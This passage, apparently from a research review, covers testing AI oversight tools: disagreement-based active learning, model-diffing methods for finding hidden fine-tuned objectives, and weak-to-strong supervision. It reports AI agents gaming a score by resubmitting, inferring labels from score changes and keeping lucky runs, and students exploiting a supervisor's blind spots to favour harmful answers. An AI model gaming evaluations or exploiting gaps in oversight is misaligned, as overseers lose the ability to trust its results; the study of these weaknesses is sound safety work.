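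Keeping all the plausible cutoffs solves this problem, because some of them give the right answer on the second group and others don't. But it can't make up for a poor set of candidates. Once only cutoffs near the best one remain, they all answer "yes" throughout the third group and are all wrong on half of it, so the disagreement rule requests no more labels there. DHM, a noise-tolerant version of CAL, records the shared answer as if it were the true label. This hides the same number of mistakes for every candidate, so the algorithm still picks the best cutoff.

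The goal of active learning is only to get close to the best candidate available, but an audit of an oversight tool has to be able to find that no candidate is good enough. Balcan and colleagues prove that for some sets of classifiers, picking a nearly optimal one takes fewer labels than measuring its error rate to the same precision.

In the cutoff example, twenty labels bring the error rate down to about one in a million if a perfect cutoff exists. Someone who doubts that assumption and wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million would have to test the cutoff on about three million randomly chosen labeled examples and find no mistakes. Disagreement querying needs far fewer labels because it assumes part of what an audit has to check.

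Another reason the exponential saving doesn't carry over to oversight tests is that CAL gains by discarding thousands of candidates at a time, whereas a test usually compares a few fixed systems, none of them perfect. The test can still save labels by skipping cases where the systems agree, but then it misses any errors they share.

*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) describes a method, IWAL, that requests each label with some probability *p* and weights the labels it receives by 1/*p*. In the main version, *p* is the largest difference between any two remaining candidates' losses on that input, over all possible labels, so it is zero where the candidates agree. With high probability, this method keeps the best candidate and ensures that the remaining candidates' losses are close to one another, but it doesn't show how large those losses are.

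A separate theorem shows that if *p* never falls below some fixed minimum, every candidate's estimated loss converges to its true loss, including the part that comes from shared mistakes. Maintaining this minimum requires extra labels on agreements, and the estimates are noisier if the minimum is small.

*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) presents a successor to IWAL that doesn't need a version space. Langford explains that the algorithm sets *p*, the probability of requesting the label, by comparing the best classifier so far with the best one that gives the opposite answer on the new input. If their error rates are close, it always requests the label. Otherwise, *p* falls as the gap widens, but stays above zero.

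Langford also describes a more direct approach, which is to search for an input that every remaining candidate gets wrong. Finding one proves that the set of candidates is inadequate, so the algorithm moves on to a richer set.

### Results on recent networks

The theoretical results on label counts assume idealised conditions, so these methods still need to be compared with random sampling on real models. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of their use in ecology, calls random sampling the most important point of comparison because active learning sometimes fails to beat it. The failures it describes involve methods that use a single criterion, such as uncertainty or diversity. The largest gains came from methods that combined uncertainty and diversity.

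*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) reports one of the clearer successes, a judge trained to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Duan, Liu and colleagues put many small classifiers on top of one shared network, and a stronger model labelled only the solutions on which these classifiers disagreed or were unsure. With half the labelling budget, the judge matched one trained on all 100,000 solutions, scoring 0.673 on ProcessBench. It beat a judge trained on randomly selected solutions at the same budget by 3.3%. Choosing solutions by disagreement alone worked less well than combining disagreement with low confidence.

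*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active learning when training language models on preferences between pairs of answers. The method chose prompts by the model's uncertainty, then pairs of answers to which the model assigned very different rewards. It barely improved win rates over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per training cycle. It did prevent some collapses in general ability, most clearly in Gemma-2B, the weakest case. This is only indirect evidence about disagreement because the method used no committee. The study was also limited to models with at most 7 billion parameters.

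A committee needs members that differ, which is hard to arrange when they all start from the same pretrained network. In *Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs*, Varga-Umbrich, Surana and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with networks that predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. They fine-tuned three copies of one network and labelled the molecules on which the copies' energy predictions differed most. Averaged over three datasets, this committee reached its target between 13.3% sooner and 13.3% later than random sampling, depending on the error measure. A method that used the network's internal representations to find poorly covered kinds of molecule was 8.3% to 38.1% faster than random sampling. Committees trained from scratch performed broadly similarly to the fine-tuned ones, so the shared starting point can't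 fully explain the committee's mixed results.

Disagreement methods also need some labels before the candidates are useful. In *No Free Lunch in Active Learning*, Rauch, Wirth and colleagues (2025) tested ways of choosing this first batch on ten text-classification tasks. Picking typical examples from different clusters usually beat random sampling for batches of up to about 300. Another diversity method, CoreSet, consistently did worse than random sampling. In later rounds, no single strategy was best on every task.

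Results for measuring a model's performance are also mixed. In one comparison in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, weighted active selection with 400 labels cut the estimation error for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to between a third and a half of the error from random sampling. For the 7-billion-parameter model, all three versions of the method did worse than random sampling with 200 labels and about as well with 400.

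Published savings can also leave out part of the cost. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* found that studies almost never count their validation labels in the reported budget. A team starting without a labelled benchmark would have to pay for those labels as well.

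## Finding the inputs on which two models differ

A tester can pick out prompts on which two models differ only if the pool contains some. If the models differ on one prompt in 100,000, a pool of 10,000 ordinary prompts will probably contain none, and the tester would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Ordinary prompts may also be getting less likely to reveal differences. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) compared the answers of 32 models from six families to the same 10,000 prompts and found that the families' answers have become more alike over time.

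Testers can search for disagreements instead. *Model diffing* means comparing two models' behaviour or internal workings to find what differs, and is named after the tools programmers use to list the changes between two versions of a file. Most studies compare a model before and after *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. A developer who uses an older, trusted version of a model to check a new one has a similar pair of models to compare.

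The main methods need different kinds of access to the two models:

| Method | What the tester needs from both models | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model pipeline | Written answers to the same prompts | Sentences describing how the answers differ |
| Crosscoder | Internal activations on the same text | Features that only one model appears to use |
| Logit comparison | Scores for every possible next token | Tokens that one model favours more than the other |
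| Input sampling | The probability of any given text | Texts to which the models give very different probabilities |

*Activations* are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads, and *tokens* are the words or pieces of words it reads and writes. If the overseer is a person, only the language-model pipeline applies, because that pipeline needs nothing but written answers.

### Describing differences in words

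Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a pipeline in which a third model describes how two models' answers differ:

1. Give both models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. Have a language model list the differences between each pair of answers.
3. Group similar differences together, regardless of which model they describe.
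4. Have the language model summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
5. Attach the hypothesis to the model that most of the group's differences point to, and drop it if that majority is below 65%.

A judge model then reads a pair of answers to each of 500 new prompts. It isn't told which model the hypothesis names, and it picks the answer that shows the behaviour more strongly, if either does. The *frequency* of a hypothesis is the share of prompts on which the judge detects the behaviour. Its *accuracy* is the share of those prompts on which the judge picks the answer from the model that the hypothesis names.

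Kempf and colleagues compared this pipeline with one built on a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activations into many *features*, of which only a few are active at a time. This method runs both models' answers through a separate model and picks out the features that are active much more often on one model's answers. The two approaches produced hypotheses that were about equal in accuracy, frequency and an automated rating of how interesting they were. The language-model pipeline gave more general descriptions. For instance, it found that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version, where the autoencoder method found more "pipe" and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed the difference, with tables in 13.9% of the preview's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's.

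In two of the comparisons, the researchers knew what the methods ought to find. Both methods reported that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. But they missed that a Gemma model had been fine-tuned to assume the user is a woman, and reported only side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and more repetitive answers.

The prompts caused the miss. The Gemma model does assume the user is female when someone asks what to wear to a wedding, but Claude rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as well suited to revealing this assumption. Kempf and colleagues collected 200 answers to each of those 57 from the original and the fine-tuned model. Both models assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them, so a better method of comparing answers would not have helped.

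Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, recovered every difference they planted, but under easier conditions. They instructed one copy of a model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with an uninstructed copy, four times for each persona. In all 144 runs, at least one group of prompts written for the other 35 personas led to a hypothesis that matched the planted difference. On average, 65% of the groups did. But they had chosen these personas because they show up clearly in open-ended text, and the main experiment didn't compare their method with any other.

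Their results on real changes to models again depended on the prompts. They examined a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Prompts about personality and values produced 135 hypotheses, none of which passed a statistical check. Prompts to complete factual passages produced 50 hypotheses. About ten passed, and most of those described vaguer and less accurate answers. A tester who used only the first set of prompts would have concluded that the training had no side effects.

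### Comparing internal features

Comparing activations can reveal differences that don't show up in answers to the available prompts. A *crosscoder* extends the sparse autoencoder to two models at once. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder learns one set of features from which it reconstructs both models' activations. Each feature has a vector **d**ᴬ for model A and a vector **d**ᴮ for model B, and the lengths of the two vectors indicate which model uses the feature:

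R = ‖**d**ᴬ‖ / (‖**d**ᴬ‖ + ‖**d**ᴮ‖)

A value near 1 means only A uses the feature, a value near 0 means only B does, and 0.5 means both use it equally.

However, training favours shared features, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models reduces the training error more than one that helps with only one. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore reserved some features for each model that the other could not use. They were also the first to apply crosscoders to models with different architectures, which matters for oversight because the overseer and the overseen model may come from different developers.

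They first tested this design on simulated activations built from 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two simulated models. The design recovered more of those 102 concepts than a standard crosscoder or another modified version did, especially when the crosscoder had fewer features than there were concepts. It usually also produced more false positives.

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared two real models for which nobody has a list of the true differences: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. To check that the Qwen feature affects behaviour, they *steered* the model by adding a multiple of the feature's vector to its activations as it wrote. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square,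 but it produced propaganda when they strengthened the feature and a more truthful answer when they weakened it. In another pair of models, they found a feature that controls refusals over copyright, a difference they had not known to look for.

Across three training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared only twice. Most of the features reserved for one model matched no meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using crosscoders to screen for possible differences and then verifying each one by other means.

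Fine-tuning can cause false positives by changing the direction in which a model represents a concept it already had. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, current methods of this type can't tell such a concept from a new one. The review adds that a feature found only in the fine-tuned model may not affect that model's behaviour, and that the original model may still be capable of the same behaviour.

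Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare a new model with a panel of four others. They learn a set of features from the panel, use it to reconstruct the new model's activations as well as possible, and learn a second set from what is left over. To test this method, they planted three objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in a Mistral model and a Qwen model. The feature in the second set that matched the planted objective ranked first in every run. On the Mistral model, the best match ranked ninth with a standard crosscoder and twelfth with a sparse autoencoder.

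However, Wu and Che produced this ranking by comparing text in which the model pursued the objective with text in which it didn't. They could do this because they already had prompts that triggered the objective. Their result is good evidence that the method can explain a known difference, but weaker evidence that it can find an unknown one.

### Planted differences can be too easy to find

Researchers know the right answer in experiments with planted differences, but the usual way of planting them leaves unusually clear traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on a single theme, such as false facts about baking cakes. They averaged the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. They converted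 this average into related words and used it to steer the fine-tuned model. The words and the steered text often clearly revealed the training theme.

They gave these clues to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been fine-tuned to do. With the clues and at most five prompts to each pair of models, the agent identified the general objective for 91% of the models. Without the clues, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. It got most of the details right for 30% of the models with the clues and for 1% without them.

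Minder and colleagues interpret the traces as overfitting. Every training text shares one theme, so the model can reduce its training error by always leaning towards that theme. Mixing in one ordinary text for every ten on the theme weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agents' average score no longer exceeded 2 out of 5. In some models, the mixing also weakened the planted beliefs. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot left almost no readable traces.

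High recovery rates on narrowly fine-tuned models are therefore poor evidence that a method will find the differences ordinary training produces. The 33 models included a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, like the one both methods caught in the comparison by Kempf and colleagues.

### Comparing next-token scores

A *logit* is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. In 2025, Aranguri and McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire proposed *logit diff amplification*, which uses logits to make rare behaviours common enough to observe. While the new model writes, the method exaggerates how its logits differ from the old model's:

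amplified logit = new logit + α × (new logit − old logit)

Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of some token from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 and leaves the other tokens' relative probabilities unchanged. With α = 2, the token's odds rise by another factor of 100, so the amplified model writes it about 9% of the time.

Kocher, West and colleagues point out in *Diff Mining* (2026) that this fails if the relevant tokens remain very unlikely after fine-tuning. A token whose probability rose from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million would need α = 7 to reach the same 9%. At that strength, the method also exaggerates every accidental difference between the models, and the text may stop making sense.

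Their own method, Diff Mining, avoids the problem by not generating any text. Both models process the first 30 tokens of about 1,000 web documents. At each position, the method records the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning has raised the most, then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. The two models must divide text into tokens in the same way, so the method suits two versions of one model better than models from different developers. It also detects only increases, so finding what fine-tuning has suppressed would require swapping the two models.

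Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on models trained on false facts about baking, mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text. At every mixing ratio, it found more relevant tokens than the activation-difference method of Minder and colleagues, and an agent given those tokens did better at identifying the training theme. The comparison may overstate Diff Mining's advantage, because it used a version of the older method that Minder and colleagues had found weaker than their main one.

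A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 planted false beliefs about what reward models prefer, for example that they favour recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to hide these beliefs. Diff Mining's top tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. The top ten included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another belief. The top tokens again depended on the choice of text. Multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems produced "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities.

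Kocher and colleagues could match tokens to the 52 beliefs because they had the list. An auditor who saw only the word "chocolate" would know which topic to investigate, but would still have to find out what the model does differently when chocolate comes up.

### Sampling the space of possible inputs

All of these methods start from prompts or texts that somebody has collected. *Model-diff* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead generates inputs from the models themselves. It starts with random tokens and keeps changing them, favouring changes that make the text more probable according to one of the models, until the text resembles something a person might write. This produces the most probable texts too often, so the method reweights the results to estimate what a uniform draw from all reasonably probable texts would contain.

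For each text, they then calculate

D = NLL_A − NLL_B

where NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is lower for texts that a model treats as more probable. A model trained on computer code would give "i=i+1" a low NLL, because programmers write it constantly, while a model trained on mathematics would give it a high one, because it is false as an equation. Liu and colleagues repeat the process with texts generated from the other model and put both sets of counts on a common scale. The result is an estimate of how many texts the models score differently, and by how much, along with examples that people can read and rate.

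The checks against a known answer tested these counts, not whether the method could find planted behaviours. In an earlier paper on a related method, *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), they trained a small model on sequences of eight digits. There are only 100 million such sequences, so they could score every one, and the sampled estimates came very close to the true counts. This confirms that the sampling works, but it doesn't show that it would find a rare failure in a large model.

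The method also has practical limits for oversight. In the earlier paper, most of the 100-token texts sampled from GPT-2 models were hard for people to understand, so they would make poor test questions. Two models can also give a question very different probabilities and still answer it the same way, so a difference in NLL doesn't necessarily mean they disagree about the answer.

### Turning a diff into test cases

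A difference found by any of these methods is a hypothesis. Before testing an oversight tool on it, the tester has to write or collect new inputs, confirm that the two models answer them differently, and get reference labels. The tester can rule out some differences immediately. For example, if one model uses tables more often than the other, a judge has nothing to decide unless their answers also differ in content.

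Pope and colleagues test each hypothesis on prompts that weren't used to form it. A language model reads the hypothesis and an answer to one of these prompts, without being told which model wrote the answer, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one model rather than the other. The hypothesis passes if these scores separate the two models better than chance. With 135 hypotheses and a 5% significance level, about seven would pass by luck even if the models were identical, so the researchers use a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries among the passing hypotheses to 5%.

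Even so, a hypothesis can pass when the difference is slight. Some passed even though their scores would correctly order a random pair of answers, one from each model, less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many hypotheses also combine several claims. One described a model as reasoning step by step, stating its ethical limits and being more open, and it could have passed if only the first claim were true. A tester should check each claim separately.

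A reliable difference may still yield few test cases. In the study by Kempf and colleagues, the hypothesis that the fine-tuned Qwen model gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 new prompts). Collecting 200 such cases from ordinary conversations would take nearly 6,000 prompts, so writing prompts that invite risky advice would be more efficient.

Suppose a diff suggests that the overseen model recommends riskier investments than the overseer does. The tester could write 400 new questions about savings, varying the person's age, income and plans, and ask both models each one several times, because answers vary from run to run. If the models consistently give different advice on 150 of the questions, experts can decide which advice is right on those 150, which then become test cases for the oversight tools. If the models differ on only a handful,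 the hypothesis was wrong or too broad.

Steering and logit amplification show how an altered model behaves, so the tester also needs to check that the unaltered model can produce the same output. In the amplification example, the token that appeared 9% of the time has a probability of 1 in 1,000 in the unaltered model. The tester would need about 3,000 samples from that model to have a 95% chance of seeing the token at least once. Until it appears, a monitor or judge has no real output to assess.

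A tool's scores on these test cases don't measure how well it works in ordinary use, as with other hand-picked disagreements. Importance weighting can't correct the scores because nobody knows how likely the search was to find a given input, so the tester needs a separate random sample of ordinary inputs.

### Faults that both models share

A diff finds what changed between two models but misses faults that both have. If a model and its predecessor both recommend the same outdated dose of a drug, their answers match, their logits for that answer are likely to be similar, and a crosscoder will probably classify the features behind it as shared. A better search doesn't help, because there is no difference to find.

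Choosing a different model for the comparison sometimes reveals differences. Wu and Che found that features learned from their panel reconstructed Qwen's activations well when Qwen was in the panel, but about seven times worse by one measure when it wasn't. The leftover features included a group connected with emergency powers, media suspensions, and law and order. Suppressing this group reduced Qwen's refusals on a set of political prompts from 100% to 64%. Wu and Che note that the four panel models were all trained in the West, and that the group might not have stood out against a panel containing models more like Qwen.

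A tester who suspects that the overseer and the overseen model share a fault can compare both with a third model from a different background, which can expose the fault if the third model doesn't have it. A fault common to all three stays hidden. Wu and Che acknowledge the same limit for their panel, where whatever every member does counts as normal. Finding no difference between two models also doesn't prove that they are the same, because classifiers that behave identically on all the available data can diverge on new inputs.

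## What weak-to-strong experiments reveal about disagreement

Two models can share a fault because one learned it from the other. This is a risk whenever developers train a model on labels from a less capable overseer. If the model learns to repeat the overseer's mistakes, the two will agree on those mistakes, and a test confined to disagreements can't find them. *Weak-to-strong* experiments measure how often this happens. Researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, then compare both models' answers with the correct ones.

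### The original experiment

OpenAI researchers introduced the design in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). For each task, they trained three models:

1. The *weak supervisor* is a small pretrained model fine-tuned on correct labels. It then labels a fresh set of examples and gets some of them wrong.
2. The *strong student* is a larger pretrained model fine-tuned only on the weak supervisor's labels.
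3. The *strong ceiling* is another copy of the larger model, fine-tuned on correct labels. It shows what the student could have achieved with perfect supervision.

The supervisor plays the part of the overseer, and the student plays the overseen model. If the student ends up more accurate than its supervisor, that is weak-to-strong generalization. The researchers measured it by the *performance gap recovered*:

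PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is a model's accuracy. A PGR of 0% means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 100% means it matches the ceiling. In one test on photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. Two students with ceilings of 63.7% and 74.9% reached 60.7% and 64.2%, which gives PGRs of 58% and 42%. The second student was more accurate but recovered less of a much wider gap, so a higher PGR doesn't always mean a better student.

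The main tests used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. They covered three kinds of task:

| Task | What the model predicts | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Yes/no answers about ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
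| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the gap was small |
| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot answers a person preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

On the language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Reward modelling, the closest of the three to how developers train chatbots on human judgements, had the worst results.

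PGR also doesn't measure whether training improved the student, because it compares the student with its supervisor and not with the student before training. In chess, some large students trained by much weaker supervisors chose worse moves than a model of the same size with no fine-tuning.

### Why overall agreement is a poor score

As with any two systems, the student's lead over its supervisor comes only from items that exactly one of them gets right. The numerator of the PGR formula therefore depends only on the items where they disagree and which one is right on each.

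Take a supervisor that answers 700 of 1,000 yes/no questions correctly, and suppose the ceiling is 95%. Four students might do as follows:

| Student | Agrees where supervisor is right (of 700) | Agrees where supervisor is wrong (of 300) | Overall agreement | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies everything | 700 | 300 | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| Copies most errors | 680 | 190 | 87% | 79% | 36% |
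| Corrects most errors | 660 | 60 | 72% | 90% | 80% |
| Departs at random | 504 | 216 | 72% | 59% | −45% |

A student that always agrees with its supervisor has a PGR of zero. When agreement is low, the student may be correcting the supervisor's errors or making new ones, as the last two rows show. With this supervisor, a student that agrees 72% of the time could have any accuracy from 42% to 98%.

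*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) links a student's gain to how much it disagrees with its teacher, but only under certain assumptions. Without them, the link can fail completely. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct two cases in which the correct answers differ but each model's outputs stay the same. The student beats its supervisor in one case and does worse in the other, and a tester could not determine which case applies from any amount of unlabelled data.

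### How many errors the students copied

Burns and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately on the items the supervisor got right and the items it got wrong. With ordinary fine-tuning, overall agreement was high on every task, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. When agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy, the two models must share errors, because the student can't match more right answers than the supervisor gives. In the second row of the table, the student agrees with a 70% accurate supervisor on 87% of items, so at least 17% of all items are shared errors (the actual figure is 19%).

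Some shared errors would have occurred without any copying, because even the ceiling model gets some of the same questions wrong. The students' accuracy during training is better evidence that they were learning their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, sometimes long before it had seen every training example once. This suggests that the students learned the task first and their supervisors' errors later. Using correct labels to stop training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 points on the language tasks.

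Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, which was surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets, including wrong ones. Overall agreement with the supervisor also fell with student size, which on its own could have meant that larger students were worse at learning from labels. But the drop in agreement was especially strong where the supervisor was wrong.

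If this pattern holds for human overseers, then as models become more capable, more of the overseers' errors will show up as disagreements. Burns and colleagues warn that it may not hold. There was no particular reason to expect their student models to be good at predicting a small language model's mistakes, but models trained on human writing may become very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes.

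A student can also repeat an error in its answers while its activations still carry information about the right answer. On a subset of the language tasks, the researchers fine-tuned students on weak labels, then used correct labels to train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. The probe averaged 78% accuracy, noticeably better than the students' own answers. A probe on the original pretrained models averaged 72%, and full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. Training on weak labels had made the right answers easier to read from the activations, though training the probe required correct labels.

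### Which errors are easiest to copy

An appendix to the same paper tests what happens when the supervisor's accuracy stays the same but its mistakes change. In the simplest version, supervisor and student are both linear classifiers that answer science questions using features from a language model. The supervisor sees only some of the features and the student sees all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student nearly did, gaining little accuracy and agreeing with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor's accuracy could explain.

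The researchers then replaced the supervisor's mistakes with an equal number of random ones. The student became substantially more accurate than its labels, because random mistakes have no pattern to learn and tend to cancel out. When they added random mistakes to the labels of an easily imitated supervisor, the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, filtering out the random mistakes but keeping the systematic ones.

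Fine-tuned language models showed the same tendency. When the researchers put the errors on the longest questions, students learned the pattern much faster than a weak model's natural mistakes. In the most extreme test, every question ended with the supervisor's opinion, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could match the supervisor just by repeating that opinion, and average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%.

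Tests that look only at disagreements can miss an overseer's consistent biases. The overseer's careless mistakes will mostly still show up as disagreements, because the model doesn't learn them. The model is more likely to learn a consistent bias, and it then makes the same errors as the overseer. For instance, if human raters tend to prefer answers that sound confident, a reward model trained on their ratings will probably learn the same preference, and the raters will see nothing wrong with its scores.

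Li and Cai prove that certain linear students inherit only the supervisor errors they can represent. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 if it can't represent their largest mistakes and 6 if it can.

The amount of training data also affects how closely a student imitates its teacher. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, ordinary fine-tuning should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a linear student that is no more powerful than its teacher, and finds that the student cannot reproduce the teacher exactly from a limited number of labelled examples. More labels from a flawed overseer could therefore reduce visible disagreements without reducing errors.

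### Permission to disagree

The most successful remedy in the 2023 experiment was the *confidence loss*, which changes what the student is trying to match. Ordinary fine-tuning penalises a student for any departure from the weak label. The confidence loss adds a second term that rewards the student for sticking to its own answer:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(*p*, weak label) + α · CE(*p*, student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1)

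Here *p* is the probability the student gives to "yes", and cross-entropy (CE) is a penalty that grows as *p* moves away from its target. The effect is the same as training on a blend of the two targets.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 70% and the student gives it 10%. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student towards 70%, which would reverse its answer. The blended target also includes the student's own answer, counted as a firm "no" (0%) and given a weight of α. For the largest students, α rose to 0.75, so the target is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 0% = 17.5%. The student becomes slightly less sure but still answers "no".

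Once α reaches 0.5, even a completely certain supervisor can't move the target more than halfway from the student's answer toward its own. If α started that high, the student would mostly be learning from its own untrained guesses. The researchers therefore raised it gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so that the student could first learn the task from the weak labels. They also set the rounding threshold so that half the answers in each batch counted as "yes", which suits balanced yes/no questions but not open-ended answers.

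The confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student. Agreement between student and supervisor fell, mainly because the students copied fewer errors. In a few of the best cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy. On yes/no questions, this happens exactly when the student corrects more than half of its supervisor's errors.

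But the loss preserves the student's confident answers whether they are right or wrong, so it helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the supervisor. It did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students, and barely helped when each question ended with the supervisor's opinion, which the student could simply copy. Average PGR in that setting was 4.6%, with a wide margin of error, compared with around 80% on the original questions.

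### What later experiments found

The nonprofit research group EleutherAI replicated the basic effect with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. Its *weak to strong* reports a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes such gains to complementary knowledge, meaning that the supervisor and student have learned different things.

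The evidence for the confidence loss is weaker. In the replication it beat ordinary fine-tuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, but a test of the average improvement gave a p-value of 0.135. This doesn't contradict the original result, since the large gains there came from much wider gaps between supervisor and student.

How PGR changes with the size of the gap between supervisor and student depends on the task. On the 2023 language benchmarks, PGR rose as students got larger, but in chess it fell. *Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) tested the same student with weaker and weaker supervisors in image recognition and found that PGR fell steadily.

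Several groups have tried using disagreements to find the wrong labels. EleutherAI trained probes on the strong model's activations and dropped the 10% of examples on which a probe disagreed most with the weak label. Students trained on the rest did worse than students trained on every example. Dropping an example removes a wrong label if the probe is right, but it removes a correct label on a hard question if the weak supervisor is right. Liu and Alahi also rejected labels on which teacher and student were inconsistent, and their method beat a single teacher by more than 15%. However, the method also matched examples to specialist teachers, so the improvement may not be due to the filter.

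Since 2023, results have changed most on preference data, where the original students had recovered little of the performance gap. In a 2026 experiment reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base in choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The team then gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 97% in five days.

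One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 93%, makes direct use of disagreement:

1. Without using any labels, train a probe to find a direction in the student's activations that separates true answers from false ones.
2. The probe can't tell which end of this direction means "true", so choose the end that agrees with the weak labels on most examples.
3. Where the probe and the weak label agree, trust the more confident of the two.
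4. Where they disagree, give the example very little weight, because at least one of them is wrong.
5. Train the student on the reweighted examples, then refine it by rewarding answers that are confident and don't change when the two options swap places.

The second step is a weak point. If the supervisor is wrong on most examples, the probe will point the wrong way, and the third step will then rate shared errors as the most trustworthy.

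The 97% figure may also overstate how well the agents' methods work, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and so tune their methods to the test questions. Some worked out correct labels from changes in the score, or kept the luckiest of many training runs. The agents' best method also worked on new datasets in mathematics and programming, which is stronger evidence for it. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where the student's untrained answers were much less accurate.

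Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. The method corrects weak labels by comparing them with the strong model's own preferences, and those preferences were too faint to help. The researchers suspect this was because they forced the model to choose between two answers in a single token.

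These results show that weak supervision can work well on preference data, at least for one pair of small models. They don't show that large gains are now routine, and *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between students trained on weak labels and models trained on correct ones. A high PGR also doesn't identify which of the supervisor's errors the student has kept, which matters if those errors all concern the same subject.

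### When a student departs for bad reasons

In all these experiments, the student's only training goal was the task itself. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen et al., 2024) added a second, conflicting goal. The students learned from a weak model to recognise the harmless answer in a pair. In one version, an extra reward pushed them further towards the harmful answer whenever they favoured it. In a more realistic version, they also trained on examples of helpful answers, since helpfulness can conflict with harmlessness.

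The researchers took the questions that a student got right without the second goal and wrong with it, and measured what share fell in the supervisor's blind spot, where a strong model trained on correct labels was at least 75% confident of the right answer and the weak model wasn't. In the reward-modelling tests, the share ranged from around 20% to more than 50%, and was higher when the gap in capability was wider. The models in these tests, from the GPT-2 and OPT families, are now old, but the researchers found a similar pattern when they trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 models directly on preferences.

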